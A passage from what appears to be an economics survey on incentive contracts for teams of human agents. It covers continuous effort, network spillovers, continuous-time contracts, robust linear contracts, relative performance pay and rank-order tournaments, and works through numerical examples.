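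Without such help, full protection is better for the principal in the two-agent example only if she thinks the probability that both agents slack is more than about 64%. Full protection guarantees her 0.27. If she instead gives each agent a share of just over 0.2, she earns 0.54 if both work and 0.12 if both slack.

When agents' efforts are complements, the extra pay needed to rule out bad equilibria rises steeply with team size. In Winter's model with an effort cost of 1 and q = 1/2, ten agents need payments totalling 20 if the principal relies on them to play the best equilibrium, and 2,046 if she requires it to be the only one. But if all ten slacked, the project would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts, so larger teams also lose the most when coordination fails.

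## Effort chosen on a continuous scale

Apart from the partners who shared their output, the agents so far have picked actions from a list. Much work varies by degree, and an agent who can choose any amount of effort has infinitely many deviations. The shortcut from the single-agent problem, known as the first-order approach, replaces all his incentive constraints with one condition. At the intended effort, a little more effort must raise his expected pay by exactly what it costs him:

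Σ (∂Fₑ(ω)/∂eᵢ) pᵢ(ω) = cᵢ′(eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is agent *i*'s effort, and the sum runs over all outcomes. With twenty agents, there are twenty equations instead of a list of billions of profiles.

### Efforts that depend on each other

Suppose that two agents each choose an effort at a cost of e²/2. The project succeeds with probability ½(e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂), and success is worth 1. The last term makes the efforts complements. With shares α₁ and α₂ of the reward, the conditions are

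e₁ = ½α₁(1 + e₂) and e₂ = ½α₂(1 + e₁).

Each agent's effort depends on the other's, so the principal has to solve for both together. The first agent's effort is e₁ = (2α₁ + α₁α₂)/(4 − α₁α₂), and the second's is the same with the subscripts swapped. With shares of 1/4, each agent supplies effort of about 0.143. If the first agent's share rises to 1/2, his effort rises to 0.290, and the second agent raises his own to 0.161 although his share is still 1/4. The principal does best by giving each agent a share of about 0.278, which leaves her 0.0775.

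### Solutions that are not equilibria

The shortcut works in this example because each agent's payoff has a single peak. Mirrlees's objection to it also applies to teams. Suppose that two agents with the same costs work on a project that cannot succeed unless their total effort exceeds 1, and is certain to succeed once it reaches 1.5. In between, the chance of success is 3x² − 2x³, where x = 2(e₁ + e₂ − 1). If each agent gets a quarter of the reward, three pairs of efforts satisfy both equations.

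| Effort of each agent | Chance of success | Expected pay of each | Cost to each | Position on each agent's payoff curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.185 | 0.222 | A peak, but lower than his payoff from idleness |
| 0.563 | 0.156 | 0.039 | 0.158 | A trough |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The highest point |

Under the first solution, each agent would rather be idle, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to work, and the principal does not keep the 0.37 calculated from the equations. To make high effort an equilibrium, she must give each agent about 28.5% of the reward, which leaves her 0.35, although both agents staying idle is still an equilibrium too.

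Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, extend to teams conditions that Rogerson gave for one agent in 1985. They assume that all efforts feed into a single number, the team's performance, which determines the probabilities of the outcomes. The shortcut is then valid at the best contract if three more conditions hold. First, more valuable outcomes must be stronger evidence of high performance. Second, higher performance must make good outcomes more likely at a diminishing rate. Third, performance must not rise at an increasing rate in any one agent's effort. The project with a threshold violates the second condition, because its chance of success at first rises at an increasing rate.

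These conditions ensure that a solution is an equilibrium, but there may be more than one equilibrium. If the chance of success is √(e₁e₂) and each agent gets a quarter of the reward, it is an equilibrium for both to exert effort of 1/8, and also for both to exert none. No choice of shares can rule out the equilibrium with no effort, because neither agent can achieve anything alone. Dasaratha and colleagues assume that the agents play the equilibrium the principal prefers.

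### Pay and position in a network

Their main result describes the best contract for any smooth technology to which the first-order approach applies. Let Y be the team's performance and P(Y) the chance of success. In the simplest case, the agents are risk neutral and agent i's effort eᵢ costs him eᵢ²/2. His productivity, mᵢ = ∂Y/∂eᵢ, is the rate at which his effort raises performance. The links between agents are the second derivatives Gᵢⱼ = ∂²Y/∂eᵢ∂eⱼ. A link is positive if more effort by one agent makes the other more productive, and negative if it makes him less productive.

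An agent's centrality, vᵢ, measures how much performance rises in total when he has a reason to work a little harder. It includes the responses of his colleagues, their responses to one another, and so on:

vᵢ = mᵢ + Σ P′(Y) αⱼ Gᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where the sum runs over the agents who work. The factor P′(Y)αⱼGᵢⱼ is the extra effort that agent *j* supplies when agent *i* supplies one more unit. It contains *j*'s share, because a colleague with no stake in the project doesn't respond. *Equity Pay In Networked Teams* (2023) contrasts this with most models of network games, where the spillovers stay fixed when someone changes the incentives.

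In the best contract, the product mᵢvᵢ is the same for every agent who receives pay. A slightly larger share for agent *i* raises his effort in proportion to mᵢ, and each unit of that extra effort raises performance by vᵢ. The larger share costs the principal the same whoever gets it, so if one agent had a higher product than another, the principal could gain by moving some pay from the second to the first. Colleagues also respond to the change in the slope of P as performance rises, but this scales the effect of everyone's pay equally and does not affect the comparison.

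With risk-averse agents and other cost functions, the condition for each outcome ω becomes

mᵢ vᵢ uᵢ′(pᵢ(ω)) / cᵢ″(eᵢ) = λ(ω),

where uᵢ′ is the agent's marginal utility of money, cᵢ″ is how fast his marginal cost rises, and λ(ω) is the same for everyone paid after that outcome. Marginal utility falls as pay rises. So among agents with the same attitude to money and equally steep marginal costs, those with a higher mᵢvᵢ earn more.

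### An example with three agents

Suppose a third agent joins the pair of complements above. The link between agents 1 and 2 still has strength 1, while agent 3's links to agents 1 and 2 have strengths 0.8 and 0.4. Performance is the sum of the three efforts plus, for each pair, the product of their two efforts and the strength of their link. The chance of success is again Y/2. If the principal gives each agent 20% of the reward, the equations give these values.

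| Agent | Effort | Productivity m | Centrality v | m × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 1.208 | 1.450 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 1.167 | 1.364 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 1.143 | 1.314 | 1.50 |

For example, agent 1's centrality is 1.208 + 0.1 × (1 × 1.364 + 0.8 × 1.314) = 1.450, where 0.1 is P′ times the share. The products differ, so the principal should move pay from agent 3 to agent 1. The efforts and centralities change as she does so, and she stops when the products are equal.

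Dasaratha and colleagues show that when all agents would be equally productive alone, as here, the sum of an agent's links weighted by the other agents' shares, Σ Gᵢⱼαⱼ, must also be the same for every paid agent. This condition determines the relative shares. The next table gives the best contract for different strengths of the link between agents 2 and 3.

| Link between 2 and 3 | Share of agent 1 | Share of agent 2 | Share of agent 3 | Principal's profit |
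|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.0775 |
| 0.4 | 0.252 | 0.216 | 0.090 | 0.0781 |
| 0.8 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.154 | 0.0808 |

When agent 2's link to agent 3 grows from 0.2 to 0.4, agent 2 loses pay, and his payoff after effort costs falls from 0.035 to 0.030. The stronger link makes agent 3 worth hiring, and the principal takes part of agent 3's share from agent 2, who works with the same colleague. The link benefits the principal but not agent 2, so he has a reason not to form it. Better-connected agents therefore don't always earn more, even though pay depends on centrality.

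### Talent, teamwork and unequal pay

The pattern is clearer when a single number describes how well each agent's effort complements everyone else's. Dasaratha and colleagues consider four risk-averse agents. Two are twice as productive as the others when working alone, while the other two are twice as good at complementing colleagues. When spillovers are weak, the more productive pair earn about 16 times as much as the others, because pay in this example approaches the fourth power of solo productivity. At intermediate strength, all four earn about the same. When spillovers are strong, pay approaches the fourth power of complementarity instead, and the better collaborators earn far more. A principal who ignored strong spillovers would forgo most of her potential profit when the chance of success rises steeply with performance.

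Complementarity can also involve the whole team at once. In a standard family of technologies with constant elasticity of substitution, each agent's effort has a weight γᵢ, and a parameter ρ measures how easily one agent's effort replaces another's. The best shares are proportional to γᵢ^(1/(1−ρ)). An agent with twice a colleague's weight gets four times as much pay if ρ is 1/2, about twice as much if ρ is near 0, and about 1.4 times as much if ρ is −1. As ρ falls further and efforts approach perfect complements, their pay approaches equality.

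Winter's ranking gives teams of complements very unequal pay only because it has to rule out equilibria in which agents slack.

### Projects that run over time

Models can also treat time as continuous. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1987 model, an agent adjusts his effort from moment to moment, and the value of his project drifts upwards with effort and fluctuates with random shocks. Although the principal could make pay depend on the project's whole history, the best contract is linear in its final value. *Contracting theory with competitive interacting Agents* (Elie and Possamaï, 2016) extends this model to several agents, each in charge of one project. An agent can also help or damage the others' projects. He enjoys doing better than his colleagues, and having his project end one unit above the average of theirs is worth γᵢ to him in money.

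The principal sees the paths of all projects, X(t), and pays agent *i* an amount pᵢ at the final date T. Let Vᵢ(t) be the sum of money that agent *i* would accept at time t in place of everything still to come: his pay, the satisfaction Γᵢ from the final comparison, his remaining effort and the risk. In equilibrium, these values satisfy one equation per agent:

Vᵢ(t) = pᵢ + Γᵢ + ∫ₜᵀ fᵢ(Z(s)) ds − ∫ₜᵀ Zᵢ(s) · dX(s).

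Zᵢ(s) lists the agent's current incentives, meaning how much Vᵢ changes when each project gains one unit of value. At every moment he chooses the efforts whose marginal gain at these rates equals their marginal cost. The term fᵢ is what all the agents' efforts then earn him at these rates, minus his own effort cost and a risk premium that grows with the square of Zᵢ.

This is a system of backward stochastic differential equations. It is "backward" because the contract fixes the values at the end, and the solution must reach those values along every path the projects might take. The equations are coupled because fᵢ includes the colleagues' efforts, which depend on their incentives and therefore on their own equations. Elie and Possamaï prove that, under technical conditions, the solutions correspond one-to-one with the Nash equilibria.

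With one agent, a solution exists under broad conditions. A higher final payment then raises the agent's value at every earlier date, and proofs can use this ordering to construct the solution. With several agents the ordering can fail, because a change in one agent's pay alters his effort, which in turn changes his colleagues' values. Elie and Possamaï cite examples by Frei and dos Reis in which even harmless-looking systems have no solution. The general results available when they wrote did not cover their problem. If several solutions exist, the contract has several equilibria.

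They avoid the difficulty by letting the principal offer only contracts that have an equilibrium, arguing that she could not predict anyone's effort under the others. If there are several equilibria, the agents choose one by an agreed rule and break ties in her favour. For any incentive rates, there must also be a combination of efforts in which each agent's effort is a best response to the others'. This holds if the projects' drift is linear in effort.

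The principal can then use the equation in reverse. She first chooses the rates Z and then calculates the payment that produces them:

pᵢ = Vᵢ(0) − Γᵢ − ∫ fᵢ(Z(s)) ds + ∫ Zᵢ(s) · dX(s),

with both integrals running from 0 to T. A solution exists because she started from one. Further assumptions make the best rates independent of chance: utility is exponential, the comparison between projects is linear, and neither costs nor the effect of effort depends on the projects' current values. If conditions also stay the same over time, pay is linear in the final values of all the projects. The rates then solve an ordinary maximisation problem.

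### Paying for rivalry

A simplified version with two agents and a risk-neutral principal illustrates these contracts. The work lasts one unit of time, and effort e on either project costs e²/2 and adds e to its expected value. Effort can be negative, which lowers the project's expected value at the same cost. The shocks are independent with variance 1. Each agent has a risk aversion of 1 and rejects any contract worth less than zero to him.

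If neither agent is competitive, every rate is 0.5. Expected output is 2, and the principal keeps 1 after paying for effort and risk. If the first agent values a lead of one unit at 0.5, the best rates for both agents become 0.75 on the first agent's project and 0.25 on the second's, so both work mainly on the first agent's project. The first agent's contract also offsets his rivalry by paying him only 0.25 per unit from his own project but 0.75 per unit from his colleague's. His pay depends on his colleague's result here to manage rivalry and mutual help, which is not the usual purpose of relative performance pay.

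The principal now keeps 1.25. Expected output is still 2, so she gains only because the competitive agent accepts lower pay when he expects to enjoy winning. If he valued a lead at more than 1, both agents would deliberately damage the second project. Elie and Possamaï conclude that firms benefit from hiring people who differ in competitiveness. That conclusion depends on the principal knowing how competitive each agent is and being able to cut his pay by the value he places on winning. Limited liability would restrict such cuts.

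Linear contracts also stop being optimal when an agent controls how much results vary. *Continuous-time incentives in hierarchies* (Hubert, 2020) shows this for a firm in which the principal sees only net profit and a manager sets the workers' pay. If a worker bears a fraction z of the shocks to his project through his pay, only 1 − z of them reach net profit, so the manager's choice of z changes how much net profit varies. The principal can measure this variability from the path of profit, and the best contract for the manager depends on both this variability and the final profit.

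### What a smooth model leaves out

With continuous effort, an agent who is slightly underpaid usually works slightly less instead of stopping altogether. The principal also needs less information to look for improvements to the contract, because the balance condition uses only the slopes and links at the current contract, not the rewards of many different teams.

Even local information may have to be very precise. Dasaratha and colleagues show that if a team consists of nearly separate groups with strong spillovers inside each, a tiny measurement error can lead the principal to favour the wrong group. Suppose each extra unit of effort by one member of a pair leads the other to add 0.98 units. Their responses to each other multiply an initial increase in effort by 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. If the principal measured 0.99 instead, she would expect a factor of 100.

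The smoothness depends on the assumption that the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. An agent who must give up another job or learn a new system before he can contribute faces a fixed cost, so his payoff can again peak at both zero and high effort.

The balance condition also applies only to agents who receive pay, and Dasaratha and colleagues leave open how to choose them. With three agents, one can check every group, but in a large team, choosing them again means searching through combinations of agents. If all links have the same small strength and some pairs have no link, finding the best contract is as hard as finding the largest group in which every pair is linked, which is an NP-hard problem.

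## A principal who does not know every available action

In the models so far, the principal knows every action the agents could take, even if she may not know their costs. In practice, employees may find shortcuts that nobody thought of when the contract was written. Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, study a principal who knows some of her team's possible action profiles and suspects there are others. The agents know the whole game. She cannot put probabilities on the unknown actions, so she judges a contract by its guarantee, the lowest expected profit it yields across all games that include the actions she knows. Within each game, the agents play the equilibrium she prefers.

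### One agent

This approach comes from a model with one agent that Carroll published in 2015. The working paper, Carroll (2012), *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, shows in a few lines why a fixed share of the reward gives a guarantee. Suppose the principal knows one action, with expected reward R₀ and cost c₀, and offers a share α. The agent chooses some action, perhaps an unknown one, with expected reward R and cost c. He could have chosen the known action, so

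αR ≥ αR − c ≥ αR₀ − c₀.

Dividing by α gives R ≥ R₀ − c₀/α. The principal therefore keeps at least

(1 − α)(R₀ − c₀/α).

If R₀ exceeds c₀, the best share is √(c₀/R₀), which guarantees her (√R₀ − √c₀)². If she knows several actions, she bases the share on the one that gives the highest guarantee.

In the single-agent example from the first section, the best contract for a principal who knows every action pays 3 after reward 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves her 3.5 and the agent 0.5. Suppose he also has a free action that produces reward 7 with probability just over 1/6 and nothing otherwise. He prefers it, and the principal keeps only about 0.67. Paying him 3/7 of every reward instead guarantees her 0.95, and paying the best share, about 58%, guarantees her 1.07.

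The step from 0.67 to 0.95 illustrates why no other contract beats a linear one. Under the original contract, the principal keeps at least 4 for every 3 she pays, whatever the reward, and her guarantee rests on this ratio alone. Paying 3/7 of every reward preserves the ratio and never pays the agent less, so the least he can earn rises, as does her guarantee. Carroll proves that a similar replacement exists for every contract with a positive guarantee that is at least as good as paying nothing.

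A linear contract limits how far the principal's profit can fall when the agent has actions she does not know about, but it does not rule out a fall. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, overstates this when it concludes that under a linear contract, any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. With a share of 1/2, the agent in the example nets 1 from either moderate or high effort. He would prefer a free action with an expected reward of 2.2, which nets him 1.1, but the principal's profit would fall from 3 to 1.1.

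### Why the agents' pay has to move together

With several agents, an action unknown to the principal may benefit one of them at the expense of everyone else. Dai and Toikka (2017) illustrate this with a tournament between two agents. The one who produces more receives a bonus, and they split it if they tie. Suppose each also has an action that the principal doesn't know about, such as taking credit for his colleague's work, which takes no effort and is sure to win against any known action. If both use it, they produce nothing and split the bonus.

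In any equilibrium with only known actions, at least one agent expects no more than half the bonus, so he would gain by switching. His colleague's best response is then to switch too. In the only equilibrium, the agents produce nothing and the principal still pays the bonus.

This can happen even when the agents aren't rivals. Suppose the principal pays each agent for his own output, and each expects to earn 4. An unknown action might raise the first agent's pay to 4.1 and cut the second's to 3. The second agent might have a response that raises his pay to 3.1 and cuts the first's to 3. Each step raises one agent's pay by 0.1 and cuts the other's by about 1, so a long enough series of steps leaves almost nothing. Dai and Toikka show how to specify the rest of the game so that the actions reached at the last step are the only equilibrium.

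To rule this out, the agents must agree on which of any two outcome distributions is better. Agents who rank the outcomes alike can still disagree about distributions. Suppose a good result pays each agent 4, a medium result pays the first agent 1 and the second 3, and a bad result pays nothing. The first agent prefers an even chance of good or bad, which pays him 2 on average, to a certain medium result, which pays him 1. The second prefers the medium result, which pays him 3 instead of an average of 2. Agents agree on every distribution only if their payments lie on a straight line, so that each extra unit of pay for one agent comes with a fixed, non-negative amount for the other. Dai and Toikka call such contracts aligned, and prove that any other contract guarantees the principal no more profit than promising the agents nothing.

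This leaves only fixed shares for a partnership that must share its output exactly. Every partner gets zero when output is zero, so if payments are linear in output, each partner always receives the same fraction of it. Among budget-balancing rules, some set of fixed shares guarantees the highest surplus.

An outside owner has more freedom. To align the agents, she only has to pay into a pool that they divide in fixed proportions, and the pool can depend on the outcome in many ways. Choosing the pool resembles the problem with one agent, and Carroll's argument shows that the best pool is a fixed fraction of the reward. The owner therefore also does best with a linear contract, even if she has detailed measures of each agent's performance.

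### The free-riding that remains

The guarantee of a linear contract follows from the function used in earlier proofs, Φ(a) = R(a) − Σ cᵢ(aᵢ)/αᵢ, which is highest at an equilibrium. Unknown actions can only raise its maximum, and the reward is at least as large as Φ. So for every known profile a, the principal keeps at least

(1 − Σ αᵢ)(R(a) − Σ cᵢ(aᵢ)/αᵢ).

Dai and Toikka show that, when the highest of these values is positive, it is exactly her guarantee. For a given profile, the best share for each agent is √(cᵢ/R), the same formula as for a single agent, and it guarantees (√R − Σ √cᵢ)². The principal can therefore secure a positive profit if and only if some known profile satisfies

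R(a) > (Σ √cᵢ(aᵢ))².

The same condition determines whether a partnership can guarantee a positive surplus. With one agent, the reward only has to exceed the cost. With *n* agents who have equal costs, the reward must exceed *n* times the total cost, as in the earlier guarantee for equal shares.

Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.64 if two agents both work and never otherwise, and success is worth 1. Working costs the first agent 0.04 and the second 0.01. The square roots of the costs add up to 0.3, so the condition requires an expected reward above 0.3² = 0.09, and the project's is 0.64. The best shares are 0.25 for the first agent and 0.125 for the second, which guarantee the principal (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25.

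In the worst case, each agent has a shortcut that takes no effort. The first agent's shortcut lowers the chance of success by just under 0.16, which reduces his expected pay by slightly less than 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. The second agent's shortcut lowers it by just under 0.08, which reduces his expected pay by slightly less than 0.01. Both take their shortcuts, the chance of success falls to about 0.40, and the principal keeps five eighths of that.

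The first agent saves 0.04 in effort, and the project loses about four times as much. With aligned pay, agents can't gain by taking pay from one another, but each still ignores most of the loss he causes. A single agent who did all the work at a cost of 0.05 would guarantee the principal 0.33. If the reward from joint work were between 0.05 and 0.09, the project would be worth doing, but no contract with the team could guarantee the principal any profit.

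### Agents known to work independently

The argument for alignment depends on unknown actions through which one agent can affect what another achieves. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, rules out such effects. The principal sees a separate result for each agent and knows that each result depends only on that agent's action and on independent chance. If she also knew every available action, she would do best to pay each agent for his own result alone. Kambhampati proves that when she doesn't, she can always improve on separate pay by making each agent's pay also rise with the others' results.

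In one example, working costs each of two agents 1/4 and always succeeds, and each success is worth 1 to the principal. The best separate contract pays 1/2 for a success. In the worst case, the agents have a free shortcut that succeeds just over half the time, and the principal keeps about 0.25 per agent. If she instead pays each agent 1/2 only when both succeed, an agent whose colleague works is no more tempted by the shortcut than before, because the colleague always succeeds. But if both take the shortcut, each earns the bonus only about a quarter of the time, and the principal keeps about 0.375 per agent.

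This comparison allows only one unknown action. With more, joint pay creates its own free-riding problem. When a colleague succeeds less often, an agent's own success is worth less to him, so he accepts a slightly worse shortcut, and then his colleague does the same. If both succeed with probability *p* and the joint bonus is *b*, a small cut in an agent's chance of success lowers his expected pay by *bp* per unit. A gradual slide from 1 to *p* therefore lowers his pay by b(1 − p²)/2, while he saves at most 1/4 in effort in total. With a bonus of 1/2, the slide can continue almost to zero, so this contract guarantees nothing. With a bonus of 2/3, it stops at *p* = 1/2. The principal then keeps 1/2 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3 per agent, the same as when both work.

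The table compares the guaranteed total profit from both agents when the principal knows that they work independently and when she doesn't.

| Pay for each agent | Guarantee if independence is known | Guarantee if any game is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for his own success | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.354 for every success, his own or his colleague's | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.667 if both succeed | 0.67 | 0.17 |

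The second contract is the best one that is linear in team output. It does badly with independent agents because it pays each of them for results he cannot influence. The joint bonus nearly matches it even without independence (0.167 against 0.172), but only because the known action never fails in this example. If the known action could lead to any of the possible outcomes, including failure, the linear contract would be strictly better than every other contract when any game is possible.

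Kambhampati characterises the best contract that treats two agents alike when both have the same set of actions and each either succeeds or fails. It pays an agent nothing if he fails, and pays him more for succeeding if his colleague succeeds too. It cannot be linear in team output, because a linear contract would also pay an agent who fails while his colleague succeeds. Bonuses for outperforming a colleague do no better than paying each agent only for his own result, since they raise the principal's wage bill when both agents shirk. With more than two levels of output, the exact form of the best contract is unknown.

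Kambhampati suggests that this may help explain a puzzle in a 2003 study by Rees, Zax and Herries. At one company, 3,287 of 3,795 salespeople were paid partly on group sales, although they worked alone. The evidence is weak, because peer pressure or concern for colleagues could also make group pay useful.

### How reasonable is the worst case?

The main argument for the worst-case standard is that a principal often can't list what her agents might do, let alone assign probabilities. Dai and Toikka give the example of an airline whose cabin crews change constantly and face different aircraft, passengers and delays. The crew can see what a situation allows, but head office can't write a separate contract for each situation. The advice that follows from the standard is also simple and requires little information. In the two-agent example, the principal needs only one expected reward and two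 costs to set the shares.

In an earlier version of his paper, *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024), Kambhampati discusses the objection that the principal considers too many games. A manager may want a robust contract and still dismiss some possibilities as absurd. For the single-agent case, Carroll replies that the result is the same if the principal fears only one unknown action. It also holds if she knows a minimum cost for each level of expected reward, which rules out large rewards produced for free. However, he concedes that the unknown action must be able to differ widely from the known ones.

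For teams, the objection is stronger against some results than others. The worst case for a linear contract needs only one shortcut per agent, which is easy to imagine. The games that rule out separate pay may need a long series of actions, each of which slightly helps one agent and badly hurts the other. A principal who finds such games implausible has little reason to give up separate pay or a joint bonus. Dai and Toikka call the prediction that all teams use linear contracts "obviously empirically false" and treat robustness as one of several forces that shape contracts.

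Linear contracts also suit a different kind of uncertainty, described by Dütting and colleagues, in which the principal knows every action's cost and expected reward but not the probabilities of particular rewards. Expected pay under a linear contract depends only on the expected reward, so not knowing the probabilities does no harm. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends the result to an agent with several tasks. For teams where the agents don't know the probabilities either, Zuo finds that unless every agent's contract is linear, with or without a fixed payment, the only equilibrium that holds under every possible distribution is for nobody to work.

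Guarding against unknown actions can also leave the principal with less. In the example with costs of 0.04 and 0.01, a principal who was sure she knew every action would offer shares of 0.0625 and 0.0156 and keep 0.59. With the robust shares, she keeps 0.40 if there are no unknown actions. The smaller shares do better even in the game that is worst for the robust contract, because the agents take the same shortcuts under either contract and she keeps 0.37 instead of 0.25.

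The robust shares help against more damaging shortcuts. Suppose the first agent has a free shortcut that cuts the chance of success to 0.1. With a share of 0.25 he still prefers to work, and the principal keeps 0.40. With a share of 0.0625 he takes the shortcut, so the second agent has no reason to work either, and the principal earns nothing. The better contract depends on how likely the principal thinks such shortcuts are, a judgement that the worst-case standard was meant to avoid.

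The principal could also ask the agents what actions they can take. Carroll proves that with one agent, offering a menu of contracts for different sets of actions cannot raise her guarantee. With several agents, she could ask each of them to describe the game and pay nothing if their answers differ. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, in which she learns every available action. Dai and Toikka rule out such schemes by assumption, as contrary to the spirit of the exercise. This is somewhat at odds with their assumption that the agents play the equilibrium the principal prefers, which would lead the agents to answer honestly. They point out, though, that the scheme would be unreliable under a stricter view of equilibrium.

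The principal can also raise the guarantee by drawing the share at random. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, find the best such lottery for one agent and extend the method to Dai and Toikka's teams. In the single-agent example above, drawing a share between 0 and about 0.7 raises the guarantee from 1.07 to 1.83, because a shortcut that is just tempting enough at one share does less damage at others. This works only if the set of unknown actions is fixed before the draw. If the agent can look for shortcuts after he learns his share, the lottery has no advantage over a fixed contract.

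## Agents whose individual results are observed

A principal can often tell her agents' results apart, as when each salesperson has his own customers. She can then pay each agent for his own result, so nobody can free-ride on a colleague. But an agent's result still depends partly on luck, and his colleagues' results may show how lucky he was. The principal therefore has to decide whether one agent's pay should depend on another's result.

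### When a colleague's result is informative

Holmstrom answered this in his 1982 article on teams. Let x be an agent's own result, e his effort and y the result of a colleague. Then y belongs in his pay only if it carries information about e that x does not. It carries none if the joint probability of the two results splits into

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x),

because a principal who knows x then finds every value of y equally likely whatever the agent did. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, illustrates the principle with insurance. If a householder can prevent a break-in but cannot influence how much the burglars take, he should pay a fixed deductible after a break-in and the insurer should cover the rest. The size of the loss says nothing more about his precautions.

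A colleague's result can tell the principal about an agent's effort if that effort affects it, or if the same luck affects both results. Without either link, competition between agents doesn't help the principal. Kambhampati's recommendation of a joint bonus for independent agents doesn't contradict this, because the bonus helps only a principal who doesn't know every action available to the agents.

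### Subtracting a shared shock

Suppose each of two agents has the result xᵢ = eᵢ + s + uᵢ, where eᵢ is the agent's effort, s is a shock common to both, such as the state of the market, and uᵢ is the agent's own luck. The shocks are independent and normally distributed, s with variance 3 and each uᵢ with variance 1. Effort costs the agent eᵢ²/2. The agents are risk-averse and value a random income at its mean minus half its variance. There is no limited liability, and the principal sets a fixed salary that makes each agent just willing to accept, so she keeps the whole surplus.

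She pays the first agent this salary plus α(x₁ − βx₂). He chooses an effort of α whatever β is, because he cannot influence x₂. So β matters only for his risk, and the variance of x₁ − βx₂ is

V = 4 − 6β + 4β².

V is 4 if she ignores the colleague's result. If she subtracts all of it, she removes the shared shock but adds the colleague's private luck, and V falls to 2. V is lowest, at 1.75, when she subtracts three quarters of the colleague's result.

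The surplus from the agent is α − α²/2 − α²V/2, which is highest at α = 1/(1 + V). The comparison reduces the risk he bears per unit of incentive, so the principal can offer stronger incentives. His share rises from 0.2 to 0.364, and the surplus rises from 0.10 to 0.182. If all the luck were private, V would be 4 + 4β², so any comparison would add risk.

*Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh 1991) gives the general formula. If an agent's result and a colleague's have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the principal should subtract ρσ₁/σ₂ times the colleague's result from the agent's, which leaves a variance of σ₁²(1 − ρ²).

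The outputs of more colleagues reveal the shock more precisely. With ten colleagues in the example, V falls to 1.10 and the surplus per agent rises to 0.24. Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out that the best contract generally has to use every agent's output, unless some statistic summarises those outputs, as the colleagues' average does here.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, gives an extreme example from Farrell. A firm can use either of two production methods, each of which has a 10% chance of being cheap. The manager can test both but dislikes doing so, and the owners see only the production cost. To make him test, they must pay him 22,026 if that cost is low and 0.33 if it is high, or 4,185 on average. If a rival firm faces the same choice, they can pay him a flat 2.72 and threaten a drastic punishment if only the rival finds a cheap method. The saving is so large because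 the manager's utility from money is logarithmic and punishment is unlimited.

### Successes, failures and limited liability

When agents are risk-neutral and have limited liability, comparing their results can reduce what the principal must pay above the cost of effort. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, show that in this case the principal should pay only after the pair of results that is the strongest evidence of effort.

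Suppose each of two agents succeeds with probability 0.6 if he works and 0.3 if he doesn't, and working costs him 0.06. To make an agent work when the other does, the principal can pay him either 0.2 whenever he succeeds, 0.5 only when he alone succeeds, or 0.333 only when both succeed. The table shows his expected pay. In the first row, a common influence raises the probability that both succeed and the probability that both fail by 0.06 each. In the last row, it lowers each by 0.06.

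| Link between the results | Paid for his own success | Paid if only he succeeds | Paid if both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| None | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If the agents' results are positively correlated, one agent's success is stronger evidence of effort when the colleague fails, because conditions were probably bad. The opposite is true if the correlation is negative.

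Effort can also link the agents' results. Fleckinger and colleagues describe two retailers who sell a manufacturer's products. If the products are complements, the first retailer's promotion brings customers to the second, so the second's good sales are evidence of the first's effort and should raise the first's pay. If both sell the same product, the first retailer's effort takes customers from the second, so the second's good sales should lower the first's pay.

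### Rank-order tournaments

The best-known form of relative pay ignores how much each agent produces and rewards only his rank. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analyse a contest in which the agent with the higher output receives W₁ and the other W₂. Output is effort plus luck. The first agent wins if the second's luck exceeds his own by less than e₁ − e₂. Let G be the cumulative distribution of this difference in luck and g its density. The first agent's expected payoff is

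W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) G(e₁ − e₂) − c(e₁).

He raises his effort until its marginal cost equals the prize gap times the increase in his chance of winning:

c′(e₁) = (W₁ − W₂) g(e₁ − e₂).

Identical agents choose the same effort, so in equilibrium

c′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0).

Only the gap between the prizes affects effort, while their level determines whether agents take part. The density g(0) measures how likely a near tie is, and extra effort changes the winner only in a near tie. When luck matters more, near ties are less likely, so the gap has to be larger to induce the same effort.

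If a unit of output is worth *v*, the first best requires c′(e) = v, and a prize gap of v/g(0) achieves it. Paying each agent *v* per unit of his own output leads to the same effort, so risk-neutral agents and their employer have no reason to prefer either scheme. For example, let *v* be 1, the cost of effort e²/2, and each agent's luck normal with variance 1. Then g(0) is 0.282, the prize gap is 3.54 and each agent chooses an effort of 1. If competition between employers passes all the output to the agents, the winner gets 2.77 and the loser has to pay 0.77, which limited liability would rule out.

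A contest also needs enough luck. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.2 instead of 1, the prize gap would be only 0.71. An agent who stopped working would lose about 0.35 in expected prize money and save 0.5 in effort, so the efforts that solve the equation would not be an equilibrium.

The two schemes differ when agents are risk-averse. Lazear and Rosen find that with normally distributed luck, quadratic costs and constant absolute risk aversion, pay for individual output is always better than a tournament if the agents share no shock. With other preferences, they report examples in which the tournament is better, but by very small margins. A shared shock favors the tournament because it moves both outputs equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the earlier example with a shared variance of 3, the best tournament yields a surplus of about 0.12 per agent, compared with 0.10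 from individual pay and 0.182 from the best linear comparison. The tournament does worse than the linear comparison because ranks discard how far ahead the winner was.

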